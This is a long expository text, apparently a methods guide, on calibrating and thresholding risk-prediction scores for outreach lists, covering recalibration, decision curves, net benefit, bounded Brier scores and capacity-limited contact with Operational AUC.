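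**Platt scaling** fits a logistic regression of the outcome on the score, which gives a constant and a multiplier. The multiplier corrects scores that are too extreme or too cautious, as in Innsbruck. The method needs more data than an intercept update, including enough people with high and low scores to estimate the multiplier. The correction is a smooth curve with a fixed shape, so it cannot fix a model whose scores are accurate up to 17% and too high above that. Van Calster and colleagues applied a similar method to ADNEX, which moved its calibration plot closer to the diagonal. The ranking did not change, because a positive multiplier keeps everyone in the same order.

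**Isotonic regression** assumes only that the true risk never falls as the score rises. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (Berta, Bach and Jordan, 2023) describes the algorithm, which sorts people by score and starts with each person's own outcome, 1 for a case and 0 for a non-case. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, the algorithm merges the two groups and gives everyone in the merged group its average outcome, until the values never fall. For example, suppose six people, in ascending order of score, have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The second value is higher than the third, so both become 0.5. That is still higher than the fourth, so all three become 0.33. The result is 0, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 1, 1.

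The small sample shows two weaknesses of the method. It gave two people a risk of 100% based on two cases, and it reduced six different scores to three values. With more data, the method produces more distinct values and more plausible extremes, but few people have scores at the top of the range. Kavaklı and Tek used isotonic regression on their dementia score, and the average score matched the observed rate of 2.27%. However, they warn that few people had high scores when they fitted the correction, so the highest corrected scores are the least reliable.

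Ties can damage a contact list. Suppose isotonic regression gives the top 800 people in the example the same value. A team with 500 places then has to choose among them at random, and its expected precision falls from 40% to 34%. Berta and colleagues prove that the ROC area cannot fall on the data used to fit the correction, because the merging only removes mistakes in the order. This guarantee does not extend to new data. In the dementia study, average precision fell from 0.142 to 0.138 after recalibration. Teams can avoid the problem by ranking people on the original scores and using the corrected ones only for thresholds, forecasts and stated probabilities.

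### Overstated risk among the people selected

Expected calibration error (ECE) gives each person equal weight, so errors on a short list hardly affect it. If a model scored the top 500 of 10,000 people at 60% when the true rate was 40%, and scored everyone else correctly, ECE would be only 0.010. Yet the list would contain 200 cases instead of the predicted 300. *Calibrating the Predictions for Top-N Recommendations* (Sato, 2024) reports an example from a video recommender, where ECE was 0.001 over all videos but 0.070 among the top recommendations for each user. Some of the top scores were too high and others too low.

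Chance errors in the scores can produce the same effect. *Calibration Matters* (Fan, Si and Zhang, 2022) gives an example with two advertisements that works equally well for people. Two people each have a true risk of 50%, and the model is equally likely to score each of them, independently, 60% or 40%, so its scores are right on average. If staff contact whoever has the higher score, that score is 60% three times in four, and the average score of the person contacted is 55%. Choosing the highest scores favours people whose scores are too high by mistake. The model is not strictly calibrated, because people scored 60% have a true risk of 50%, but comparing the average score with the average risk would not reveal this.

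Fan and colleagues reduce the problem by pulling all scores towards the average, by an amount that depends on how much predictions vary when the model is retrained. When Sato tried this correction, it increased the error in almost all cases because it lowered scores that were already too low. He got better results by dividing the top 20 items into groups of five by rank and fitting a separate correction to each group. In one test on film ratings, isotonic regression fitted to all films increased the error among the top 20 from 0.075 to 0.177 stars, while the version fitted to the top 20 reduced it to 0.026. Recalibrating on everyone can therefore make scores less accurate for the people on the contact list.

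*Lost in the Funnel* (Somani, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a model is calibrated at every score and selection depends only on the score, as with an ordinary threshold or top k, the model is also calibrated for the people selected. Calibration can fail when selection uses something else that predicts the outcome. Suppose the top 500 people in the example have accurate scores of 40%, so 200 of them would have the outcome. Before the calls begin, staff remove 100 people who are already in another service's care, 60 of whom would have had the outcome. The other 400 include 140 cases, or 35%, so the scores are 5 points too high for the people still on the list.

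Somani and colleagues measured expected calibration error (ECE) in a large search-advertising system, where the score estimates whether an advertisement is relevant. ECE was 1.6 to 1.9 points when the model produced the scores, and 7.8 to 8.1 points after later filters had removed some of the advertisements. Almost all of the increase came from the filters keeping advertisements that were less relevant than others with similar scores. The team then fitted an isotonic correction to about 500,000 advertisements that had passed the filters in an earlier week. In a 20-day live experiment, this cut the error by 60% in one region and 71% in the other. They advise refitting periodically, because the correction changes which items get through. A contact team could fit the same kind of correction to the people who remain after staff have edited the list, although few teams will have nearly as much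 data.

A model that is perfectly calibrated on past data can still lead to bad decisions in situations that the data rarely covered. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which an accurate, calibrated model predicts large benefits from the treatment it chooses, but the treatment has none. The prediction fails because the model chooses a treatment where past data were sparse.

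### Calibrated subset selection

Some newer methods skip the question of whether scores are calibrated and test the selection rule directly on held-out people. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (2025) does this for cancer patients, and gives approximate guarantees on how many of the selected patients will have the event. For contact lists, the more useful guarantee is usually about the number of true cases found. Wang, Joachims and Gomez Rodriguez (2022), in *Improving Screening Processes via Calibrated Subset Selection*, provide one that works with any model. It requires the scores of the N people in the new population and a calibration sample of n past people with known scores and outcomes. The procedure has four steps:

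1. The team chooses the number of true cases it wants, c, and the probability α that it will accept of the guarantee failing.
2. For each possible threshold, software counts the people in the calibration sample who both scored at least that much and had the outcome, and divides by n.
3. It takes the highest threshold at which this share is at least c ÷ N + √(ln(2 ÷ α) ÷ (2n)).
4. The team contacts everyone in the new population whose score reaches the threshold.

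The square root is a safety margin for chance variation in the calibration sample. With probability at least 1 − α, the list will contain at least c true cases on average. Suppose the team in the example wants 300 cases and accepts α = 10%. If it knew every risk exactly, a list of about 920 people would do. If the calibration sample has the same pattern of risk as the example, the method gives these lists:

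| People in the calibration sample | Safety margin, in cases per 10,000 | Length of the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 387 | about 4,410 |
| 10,000 | 122 | about 1,680 |
| 100,000 | 39 | about 1,120 |

A small sample therefore makes the guarantee harder to meet. With a sample of 1,000 people, a team that wanted its list to include 700 of the 1,000 cases would get no threshold, because even a list of everyone would not satisfy the margin.

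Wang and colleagues tested calibrated subset selection on US census data, with employment as the outcome. The target was a list with an average of five qualified people from each pool of 100. Lists based on raw scores, Platt scaling and isotonic regression didn't reliably meet the target because they made no allowance for error. Calibrated subset selection met it more often than its guarantee required, and selected more people when the model was less accurate.

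The guarantee holds on average over many populations, so any single list may fall short. Wang and colleagues also derive a bound for single lists. With a target of 300 cases, the bound implies an 80% probability that a list will include at least 262. With a target of five, the bound is below zero and therefore uninformative. The method also assumes that new people resemble the calibration sample, which fails if the base rate drifts. Finally, it fixes the expected number of cases but not the length of the list, so a team with 500 places may be unable to use the result.

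Local data are often too scarce for methods of this kind. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) examined a related method for a clinical model moved to a setting with a different base rate. The method needed nine patients with the event to set the threshold, but the 31 local patients reserved for this would include only about seven on average. Even with 40 patients, there was a 40% chance of having fewer than nine with the event.

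### One cut-off for two groups

A model can be calibrated overall while its scores mean different things for different groups. Suppose half of the people in the example's second and third bands have long records and the other half have recently moved to the area, so that the model knows little about them:

| Score | People with long records | Their true risk | Recent arrivals | Their true risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
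| 24% | 250 | 18% | 250 | 30% |
| 15% | 500 | 9% | 500 | 21% |

The scores are right on average within each band. But a threshold of 20% selects 250 people with long records whose risk is 18%, and leaves out 500 recent arrivals whose risk is 21%. A separate calibration plot for each group would show this. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* checks a hospital model this way by race, gender, hospital and type of insurance.

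Recalibrating each group separately corrects the scores, but it requires enough cases in each group. Recalibration also changes the ranking, so subgroup calibration matters even to a team with a fixed number of places. With 1,000 places, and assuming the top 500 are equally risky in both groups, the team would replace the 250 people with an 18% risk with 250 recent arrivals with a 21% risk, and would find about 328 cases instead of 320.

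Small errors that remain after this correction do limited harm. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) presents a method that turns scores calibrated within each group into decisions that are equally precise in every group. If no score is wrong by more than 3 points, the gap in precision between groups is at most 6 points.

Calibrated subset selection also has a version that sets a separate threshold and target for each group. Wang and colleagues tested it by making the model progressively less accurate for people who were not white. With a single threshold, the lists included fewer and fewer of these people, while separate thresholds kept enough qualified people from both groups on the lists. A group with less data or less accurate scores gets a lower threshold, so the organisation contacts more people to make up for the uncertainty.

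## Weighing false alarms against missed cases

A threshold sets how many needless contacts an organisation will accept to reach one person who would otherwise have the outcome. The right threshold depends on how many times worse a missed case is than a needless contact, so the 20% threshold in the example of 10,000 people won't suit every organisation. An organisation that can estimate this ratio, even roughly, can calculate its threshold from it.

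### From costs to a threshold

Suppose that reaching a true case is worth B, after subtracting the cost of the contact, and that a needless contact costs H. If a person's risk is p, contacting them brings an expected gain of p × B and an expected loss of (1 − p) × H. The gain is larger when

p > H ÷ (B + H)

If reaching a true case does four times as much good as a needless contact does harm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (4 + 1), or 20%. Counting the harm of a needless contact as one unit, calling someone whose risk is 24% gains 0.24 × 4 − 0.76 × 1 = 0.20 units on average. Calling someone whose risk is 15% loses 0.25 units on average. At this threshold, the team in the example should call only the top 1,000 people, if it has the staff.

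The threshold odds, t ÷ (1 − t), equal H ÷ B, so each threshold implies a rate of exchange between false alarms and true cases:

| Threshold | Threshold odds | False alarms accepted per true case |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | 19 |
| 10% | 0.111 | 9 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 4 |
| 40% | 0.667 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |

The last column describes people exactly at the threshold. The whole list of 1,000 has only about two false alarms per true case, because most people on it have a risk above 20%.

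Flores and colleagues count costs differently, using a model from 1920s weather forecasting. Every contact costs C, every missed case loses L, and the threshold is C ÷ L. If a contact costs 1 and a missed case loses 5, the threshold is again 20%, because reaching a case saves a net 5 − 1 = 4. A manager who says a missed case is five times as bad as the cost of a call is therefore accepting four false alarms per true case.

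B also depends on how well the contact works. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. The drug is worth taking only if the patient's risk of a heart attack is above 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. In the same way, a phone call that rarely changes anything needs a higher threshold than one that often does.

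### What the costs contain

*Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves* (Kerr, Brown and colleagues, 2016) defines the cost of a needless intervention broadly, to include money, time, stress and harm to health. Staff time is the easiest part to measure, and it ranges from a few minutes for a reminder call to hours for a crisis team's visit. Needless contact can also harm the person contacted. Patients may worry after learning that a model rated them high risk, and teachers may treat a pupil differently once they see the child as a likely dropout. Someone who gets an unwanted visit from a mental health worker may trust the service less and avoid it later, when they need it.

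An unneeded service can also do harm. Prostate biopsies are painful and can cause sepsis, so Vickers and colleagues consider a threshold below 2% or 3% a stretch. They find such a threshold plausible for skin biopsies, which are much safer. The same score may therefore need a much higher threshold for a report to the police or a parent than for a text message.

Needless alerts also make staff less likely to act on later alerts. This harm grows with the length of the list, but H is fixed in the formula. A team can account for this by estimating H for a list of about the planned length and estimating it again if the list grows.

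### Net benefit

Net benefit uses the same rate of exchange to judge a whole list. If N is the number of people in the population and t is the threshold, then

net benefit = true cases ÷ N − (false alarms ÷ N) × t ÷ (1 − t)

At a threshold of 20%, each false alarm cancels a quarter of a true case:

| People contacted | True cases | False alarms | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
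| Top 500 | 200 | 300 | 0.0125 |
| Top 1,000 | 320 | 680 | 0.015 |
| Top 2,000 | 470 | 1,530 | 0.00875 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 9,000 | −0.125 |

A net benefit of 0.015 is equivalent to finding 150 true cases among the 10,000 people and raising no false alarms. The highest possible net benefit is the base rate, here 0.1. Kerr and colleagues prefer to divide net benefit by the base rate, which puts the list of 1,000 at 15% of the maximum. Van Calster and colleagues report an objection from decision scientists, who argue that dividing by the base rate hides an important part of a model's usefulness.

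The list of 2,000 has a positive net benefit because its precision, 23.5%, is above the 20% threshold, but the second thousand people reduce that benefit. They include 150 true cases and 850 false alarms. The false alarms cancel the benefit of 212.5 true cases, so adding this group lowers net benefit by 0.00625. A team that checked only whether the whole list's precision was above 20% would still accept the longer list.

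The inflated scores lead to this mistake. They put 2,000 people above the 20% threshold, which gives a net benefit of 0.00875. Accurate scores with the same ranking would give 0.015, so the inflation loses 42% of the attainable net benefit. Kerr and colleagues point out that it is inconsistent to derive a threshold carefully from costs and then apply it to scores that are not accurate probabilities.

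In the Michigan test, Epic's sepsis model correctly flagged 843 patients and raised 6,128 false alarms. The alerts had a positive net benefit only if the hospital would accept more than 7.3 false alarms per true case, which means a threshold below 12%. If only the 183 alerts about patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time count as useful, the threshold would have to be below 2.6%.

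### Decision curves

Organisations often know only roughly how to weigh a false alarm against a missed case. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed a way to deal with this in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), which compares models that predict whether prostate cancer has spread to the seminal vesicles. A decision curve plots a model's net benefit at every plausible threshold, next to the net benefit of contacting everyone and of contacting nobody. The table below gives these net benefits for the example, in true cases per 10,000 people. The rival model is the one with the larger ROC area, and its scores are assumed to be calibrated.

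| Threshold | Original model | Same model, inflated scores | Rival model | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 526 | 526 | 684 | 526 |
| 10% | 300 | 0 | 444 | 0 |
| 20% | 150 | 88 | 125 | −1,250 |
| 30% | 71 | 29 | 0 | −2,857 |
| 50% | 0 | −100 | 0 | −8,000 |

Contacting nobody always has a net benefit of zero. The original model does better than contacting everyone or contacting nobody at every threshold from 5.2% to 40%, so anyone who would accept between 1.5 and 18 false alarms per true case should prefer it to having no model. The rival model is better than the original at thresholds below about 18%, and the original is better above that.

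At a threshold of 50%, the model with inflated scores is worse than no model, because it lists 500 people whose true risk is 40%. Accurate scores avoid this. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (Chi and Birbil, 2026) cites a proof that a model calibrated at every score never has a lower net benefit than contacting everyone or nobody. Scores that are too low can also do harm. Vickers and colleagues describe a prostate biopsy model that underestimated the risk of cancer and so did worse than a biopsy for every man with a raised blood test.

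Contacting everyone can be hard to beat when the outcome is common. ADNEX, a model for ovarian tumours, has an ROC area of 0.91. At a threshold of 10%, it recommended advanced surgery for 414 of the 434 women with malignant tumours and 164 of the 460 with benign ones. Its net benefit was 0.44, but operating on everyone would have scored 0.43, because almost half of the women had cancer. The model looks more useful when the difference is expressed as operations avoided. It spared 296 women a needless operation but missed 20 cancers, each of which counts as nine needless operations at this threshold. Subtracting 180 for the missed cancers leaves 116, which is equivalent to 13 fewer needless operations per 100 women with no extra missed cancers.

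A decision curve can't show which threshold to use. In the example, the original model's net benefit is highest at the lowest thresholds, so a team that picked the highest point would call everyone. The curve rises to the left because a lower threshold gives less weight to false alarms. Kerr and colleagues add that the data behind a curve contain only scores and outcomes, not what a contact costs or achieves.

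A team can also fix the costs first and then search past data for the cut-off with the lowest total cost, which compensates for inaccurate scores. With the inflated scores and a cost ratio of four to one, any cut-off above 28% and up to 40% gives the lowest total cost and selects the right 1,000 people. For ADNEX, whose scores were too low, Van Calster and colleagues found that the cut-off with the lowest total cost was 6% instead of 10%. The search amounts to recalibrating the scores near the threshold, so the team needs reliable local outcome data.

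To account for the burden of collecting extra information for a model, Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many people the team would put through a perfect test to find one true case, then subtracting 1 divided by that number from the model's net benefit. If the original model required a questionnaire that the team would give to 1,000 people to find one case, the deduction would be 0.001, or 10 cases per 10,000 people. At a threshold of 20%, the model's lead over its rival would shrink from 25 cases to 15.

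### Which measure suits which decision

Flores and colleagues argue that the right measure depends on whether an organisation will judge each person against a threshold or fill a fixed number of places on its list, and on whether it knows that threshold or number when it chooses the model.

| | Each person judged against a threshold | Fixed number of places |
|---|---|---|
| Known when choosing the model | Net benefit | Precision at k, recall at k |
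| Uncertain when choosing the model | Brier score, log loss | ROC area, average precision |

With a fixed number of places, the costs drop out of the comparison. If a list of k people has TP true cases, the other k − TP people are false alarms, so

net benefit at k = [TP ÷ (1 − t) − k × t ÷ (1 − t)] ÷ N

When every model fills the same number of places, only the number of true positives differs, so the model that finds the most cases has the highest net benefit at any threshold. Precision at k and net benefit at k therefore rank models alike. With 500 places and a threshold of 20%, the original model has a net benefit of 0.0125 and the rival 0.00625. At 30%, the figures are 0.0071 and zero. Changing the threshold changes the size of the gap but not the order. Net benefit also shows whether the list is worth making, and the rival's list is not worth making at thresholds above 30%.

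The ROC area is suitable when the number of places could be almost anything. For a calibrated model, it is equivalent to averaging the harm from errors over many thresholds, with the model's own scores as the thresholds. In the example, half of all people score 5.2%, so half of the weight goes to that threshold, at which finding a true case is worth 18 false alarms. Only 5% of the weight goes to a threshold of 40%. Flores and colleagues object that the model's scores then determine how bad each kind of error is considered to be, although developers train models to predict outcomes, not to weigh harms.

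Accuracy belongs in the top left of the table, as a special case of net benefit with a threshold of 50%. It suits decisions where both kinds of error are equally bad, which is rarely true when the errors are a needless phone call and a missed cancer. Researchers still often report it. In the survey of 2,610 papers from 2024, 55.8% of those with a yes-or-no model at ICML, a general machine-learning conference, reported accuracy, as did 61.3% at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability. At CHIL, a health conference, 78.8% reported the ROC area and 33.6% reported accuracy. Fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score or log loss.

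Flores and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly use measures designed for known thresholds or fixed quotas, when most real decisions involve an uncertain threshold and no quota. Their evidence about real decisions is weaker. Results from a stronger language model suggested that nearly all of the papers dealt with separate decisions about each person, but they left this out of their summary because it required more complex reasoning, and they checked only a handful of papers by hand. Many contact lists have quotas. Johnson County's crisis team has 100 places a month, so recall at 100 is a good measure for it.

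### Averages over many thresholds

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each person's risk score, written as a fraction, and their outcome, which is 1 for a case and 0 for a non-case. Someone with a risk score of 0.4 contributes 0.36 if they have the outcome and 0.16 if they don't. A lower Brier score is better. In the example, accurate risk scores give a Brier score of 0.083.

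The Brier score also measures the harm from wrong decisions. If a false alarm at threshold t carries a penalty of t and a missed case a penalty of 1 − t, the two penalties have the ratio that the threshold implies. Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024), in *Weighted Brier Score*, show that the average penalty over all thresholds from 0 to 100%, with equal weight on each, is exactly half the Brier score. Log loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. It averages the same penalties but gives far more weight to extreme thresholds. A threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%, so log loss suits decisions in which one kind of error is far worse than the other.

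Few organisations have any use for an average over all thresholds. A 2017 critique by Melissa Assel and colleagues made this point about the Brier score, because no doctor would consider most of those thresholds. Flores and colleagues answer it with a bounded version that covers only a plausible range. For a range of 10% to 30%, the steps are:

1. Raise every score below 10% to 10%, and lower every score above 30% to 30%.
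2. Calculate the Brier score of the adjusted scores. In the example this is 0.0848.
3. Subtract the Brier score of a perfect model after the same adjustment, with cases at 30% and non-cases at 10%. This is 0.058.
4. Divide by the width of the range, 0.2. The result is 0.134.

Log loss has a similar bounded version. The choice of range can change which scores look better:

| Scores | Brier score, all thresholds | Bounded Brier score, 10% to 30% | Net benefit at 20% |
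|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.083 | 0.134 | 0.015 |
| Inflated | 0.092 | 0.158 | 0.00875 |
| 10% for everyone | 0.090 | 0.160 | 0 |

The inflated scores have a worse ordinary Brier score than giving everyone the base rate, which would not help the team decide whom to call. Over the plausible range of thresholds, the inflated scores are slightly better. The two bounded values are close because the inflated scores do well at some thresholds in that range and badly at others.

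Flores and colleagues found a similar reversal with real data on breast cancer. Doctors disagree about how high a woman's risk should be before they offer the preventive drug tamoxifen, and guidelines give thresholds from 1.66% to 3%. A model tuned to a 2% threshold had a much worse Brier score than the alternatives (0.0415 against 0.0263) but the best bounded score for thresholds from 1.66% to 3% (0.000545 against 0.000662). They also repeated the critics' simulation, in which the test with the highest net benefit at a 5% threshold had one of the worst Brier scores. That test ranked first on the bounded score for thresholds from 5% to 20%.

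Developers can also weigh false alarms against missed cases when they train the model. Chi and Birbil train a simple points system, which gives each characteristic a whole number of points, to maximise net benefit over a chosen set of thresholds. In tests on eight public datasets and a large set of credit records, the system achieved high net benefit and was competitive on ranking and calibration.

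### What medical models should report

In *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), Van Calster and colleagues review 32 measures for models that support medical decisions. They argue that a measure should be proper, which means that wrong probabilities are not expected to score better than the correct ones. It should also either describe only statistical performance or correctly account for the consequences of errors. Seventeen of the measures meet both criteria.

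F1, which averages precision and recall, is the only measure that fails both. In the example, F1 is highest, at 0.32, for the list of 1,000 people, regardless of how much a needless contact matters. The Youden index, which is recall minus the share of non-cases on the list, is highest for the list of 2,000. It uses the base rate as the threshold, so a team that relied on it here would accept nine false alarms per true case without having decided to. When the reviewers recalibrated ADNEX, its probabilities became more accurate, but most of the summary measures of classification, including accuracy and F1, got worse.

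They recommend that every study report the ROC area, a calibration plot, a measure of usefulness such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the scores of people with and without the outcome. Precision and recall are optional.

Both groups want to set the threshold according to the consequences of the decision, and both reject accuracy as a general measure, but they disagree about the ROC area and the Brier score. Van Calster and colleagues keep the ROC area in every report because it measures only ranking. They find the Brier score useful for comparing models on the same data, but less informative than separate results for ranking and calibration. Flores and colleagues reply that when one model ranks better and the other is better calibrated, a reader has no principled way to combine an ROC area with a calibration error, whereas a bounded Brier score measures both kinds of error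 on one scale.

A contact team can first use decision curves to check whether one model is better across the whole plausible range of thresholds. If one is, the team can choose it. If the curves cross inside the range, as those of the original and rival models do at 18%, the team can use the bounded score to find the model with the lower average loss. Over 10% to 30%, the original scores 0.134 and the rival 0.135, so a team with no better idea of how to weigh false alarms against missed cases has little reason to prefer either.

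### Objections to net benefit

Many people doubt that anyone can put numbers on B and H. *Decision curve analysis revisited* describes their ratio as typically subjective and says that it varies between clinicians and between patients. Vickers and colleagues reply that nobody can act on a score without some threshold. A 40% risk of cancer cannot guide a decision about a biopsy if nobody knows whether 40% is high. They suggest asking a concrete question, such as how many biopsies a doctor would do to find one serious cancer. An answer of ten means a threshold of 10%. For ADNEX, discussions with clinicians in several countries produced a range of 5% to 40%, and the model had a higher net benefit than either simple policy across that range. The reply is weaker where the curves cross within the range, because the choice then depends on the judgement that people find hard to make.

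The balance of benefit and harm also differs between people. Zhu and colleagues give the example of cancer surgery, which offers younger patients more years of life. If the threshold is 10% for the young and 20% for the old, a risk of 15% justifies surgery for a younger patient but not for an older one. A single decision curve cannot represent both groups. Kerr and colleagues simulate two models with nearly identical curves for a whole population, which consists of two groups with thresholds of 40% and 60%. Reading the second model's overall curve at those thresholds gives net benefits of 0.196 and 0.134, but the true values within the groups are 0.143 and 0.191. Each model is better for one of the groups. Kerr and colleagues recommend a separate curve for each group, which requires enough cases in each.

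When the harms of false alarms and missed cases vary from person to person and people don't fall into clear groups, averaging over thresholds can represent the variation. Zhu and colleagues replace the Brier score's equal weights with a curve that peaks at the most common threshold, such as one in eight. Flores and colleagues prefer a plain range because they doubt that practitioners can say how widely thresholds spread around the peak. They also warn against averaging net benefit, which is measured in true cases found and so assumes that finding one is worth the same to everyone. Prostate cancer patients may agree on the value of survival but disagree about how bad the side effects of treatment are, and those who dread the side effects gain less from treatment. The Brier score allows for this by keeping the harm of a missed case fixed and varying the harm of treatment.

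Net benefit also assumes that the team can contact everyone above the threshold, which fails when places are limited. It further assumes that every true case gains equally from contact, which matters if the people at highest risk are the hardest to help, as the Johnson County researchers suspected. If contact did the 200 true cases in the top 500 only a quarter as much good, B would equal H for that group and its threshold would be 50%. The group's risk is 40%, so the harm from false alarms would outweigh the benefit of calling them. Vickers and colleagues point to a version of decision curves for models that estimate how much each person would benefit, which removes the need to assume equal gains.

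## Where to cut the list when staff are few and people may not respond

Net benefit counts a case as found once the person is on the list, even if they never respond or cannot get a place. In Chan and colleagues' funnel model, contact only raises the chance that someone asks for a service. The model also gives the best list length when places are limited. It separates the number of people staff can contact from the number the service can take in. For example, a hospital might be able to text 5,000 patients a week but scan only 300.

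### Idle places and crowding out

In the model, if more people ask for the service than there are places, the service picks among them at random, roughly as first-come, first-served booking does. For a yes-or-no outcome, the value of serving someone is their risk, so the total value is the expected number of cases who get a place.

The example in the paper has 100 people and 20 places. People ask for the service 10% of the time without contact and 60% of the time with it. Their risks range evenly from 0 to 100%, and the scores rank them perfectly.

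| People contacted | Requests from people not contacted | Requests from people contacted | People served | Average value of a person served | Total value served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 9 | 6 | 15 | 0.65 | 9.75 |
| Top 20 | 8 | 12 | 20 | 0.70 | 14.0 |
| Top 30 | 7 | 18 | 20 | 0.71 | 14.2 |
| Top 40 | 6 | 24 | 20 | 0.70 | 14.0 |

In the third row, the 70 people not contacted have an average risk of 35%, and 7 of them ask. The 30 people contacted have an average risk of 85%, and 18 of them ask. The average risk over all 25 requests is (7 × 0.35 + 18 × 0.85) ÷ 25 = 0.71, so 20 places give 20 × 0.71 = 14.2.

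Contacting only the top 10 leaves five places idle. Contacting the top 20 fills every place, but contacting 30 is slightly better because it reduces what Chan and colleagues call cannibalization, in which low-risk people take places that higher-risk people would have used. With 20 people contacted, 8 of the 20 requests come from the rest of the population, whose average risk is 40%, compared with 7 of 25 when 30 are contacted. Beyond 30, the extra people contacted start to crowd out those already being served, who have higher risks.

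Once the places are full, contacting one more person helps only if that person's risk is higher than the average risk of the people getting places. In the example, the next person's risk equals that average at 0.71, so the best list is the 29 people with the highest risk.

### The lower of two thresholds

Chan and colleagues prove that the best threshold is always the lower of two. One threshold brings in just enough requests to fill the places. If a is the chance that someone asks without contact and b the chance with contact, the share of the population to contact is

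(places ÷ population − a) ÷ (b − a)

which is (0.20 − 0.10) ÷ (0.60 − 0.10) = 20% in the example. The other threshold gives the highest average value per place, here by contacting the top 29%. A lower threshold means a longer list, so the team should contact 29 people. The proof treats the number of requests as equal to its average, and the error this causes per person shrinks towards zero as the population and the number of places grow.

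The result depends heavily on how many places there are:

| Places per 100 people | List that just fills them | Value served | Best list | Value served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Nobody | 5.0 | Top 29 | 7.1 |
| 20 | Top 20 | 14.0 | Top 29 | 14.2 |
| 40 | Top 60 | 26.0 | Top 60 | 26.0 |
| 60 | Everyone | 30.0 | Everyone | 30.0 |

Simply filling the places is right when nobody asks for the service without being contacted, because no unprompted requests can then crowd anyone out. It is also right when places are plentiful, which here means about 25 or more per 100 people. With 10 places, the ten people who ask unprompted fill them all, but a team that therefore does no outreach loses 30% of the value it could have had. With 20 places, the loss is only about 1%. The correction for crowding out therefore matters mainly where unprompted requests already use up most of the service.

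If a team cannot contact everyone the rule recommends, it should contact as many people as it can, starting from the top of the list.

To apply the same calculation to the example of 10,000 people, suppose that, whatever their risk, 2% ask for the service if nobody calls and 42% ask if someone does. Without any calls, there are 200 requests, including 20 from cases.

| Places | List that just fills them | Cases served | Best list | Cases served |
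|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Nobody | 20 | Top 500 | 50 |
| 400 | Top 500 | 100 | Top 500 | 100 |
| 600 | Top 1,000 | 148 | Top 1,000 | 148 |

If the team calls the top 500 people on the list, a quarter of the people asking for the service are cases. The next 500 people have a risk of 24%, so calling them would very slightly lower that share, and there is no reason to do so until the service has more than 400 places. Filling 600 places would take 1,000 calls, but the team has time for only 500, so 200 places would stay empty. Hiring another counsellor to provide the service would not help in that case, because the team is short of callers.

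A threshold based on costs does not change with the number of places. A team that accepts four false alarms per true case would list 1,000 people whether the service had 200 places or 600. Chan and colleagues show that a fixed threshold of this kind generally matches the best one at only a single level of capacity. Costs still matter for deciding whether a contact is worth making at all, but they do not determine whether anyone will be free to help the person who responds.

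### Choosing a model with Operational AUC

The best list is never shorter than the one that maximises value per place, so how well a model ranks the people above that point is irrelevant. The ROC area counts performance there anyway. Chan and colleagues propose a replacement, Operational AUC, which covers only the lists a team would actually use. An evaluator sets out the levels of capacity the team expects, finds the model's best threshold at each level, and averages the results. If s is the number of places as a share of the population, x the share of people contacted and r the recall of that list, each level contributes

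s × (a + (b − a) × r) ÷ (a + (b − a) × x)

The fraction is the lift among the people who ask for the service. When every place fills, the whole expression is the share of all cases who get a place. In the example of 10,000 people and 400 places, that share is 0.04 × (0.02 + 0.4 × 0.2) ÷ (0.02 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.10, or 100 of the 1,000 cases.

The rival model has a larger ROC area, but even its best list puts only 88 cases into those 400 places. With 1,000 places it does better, with 220 cases to the original's 208. The two models perform equally at about 830 places, so a service that expects to have between 400 and 600 places should keep the original.

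Operational AUC needs more information than the ROC area does. The team must know how often people ask with and without contact, and how capacity is likely to vary. A team that knows its capacity exactly can skip averaging over capacity levels and compare models by the number of cases served.

### The sepsis simulation

Chan and colleagues tested these ideas on records of 85,160 patient stays at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals. The hospital system was considering alerts that would put high-scoring patients on a watch list for a physician assistant, who covers about 200 patients per shift. The researchers drew 200 patients at random, applied a threshold, simulated which patients the assistant checked, and counted those who developed sepsis within eight hours. They repeated this 8,000 times and varied the number of patients the assistant could check between 10 and 100.

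The researchers assumed that the assistant would be prompted to check 10% of patients without an alert and 60% of patients with one. They used two fixed thresholds, flagging the top 20% and the top 40% of patients, as examples of what a hospital might choose to catch enough cases while limiting alerts. These thresholds achieved up to 40% less value than the best threshold. To make up a 40% loss, a hospital would need about 67% more checking capacity.

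They also compared the second version of Epic's sepsis model with one they had trained themselves. Epic's had the larger ROC area, 0.826 against 0.806. But when the assistant could check only 10 to 30 patients, the assistant checked 13.1% more sepsis patients on average with the researchers' model, and up to 22.8% more. Operational AUC ranked the models correctly over that range, at 0.39 for the researchers' model and 0.34 for Epic's. The best cutoff was the top 4.6% of patients for the researchers' model, or about nine per shift, and the top 8% for Epic's, or about sixteen.

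### How far the assumptions hold

Crowding out occurs because places are assumed to be allocated at random, but many services could instead serve people in order of risk. In the example with 100 people, a service that contacted the top 30 and then gave its 20 places to the highest-risk people who asked would serve a value of 16.5, compared with 14.2 under random allocation. Contacting everyone would raise that only to 16.7 and would mean turning away 40 people, so serving people in order of risk adds far more value than contacting more of them. Chan and colleagues simulated services that allocated half or all of their places by score. Their rule stayed close to the best threshold except at very low capacity, while the fixed thresholds lost up to 50%.

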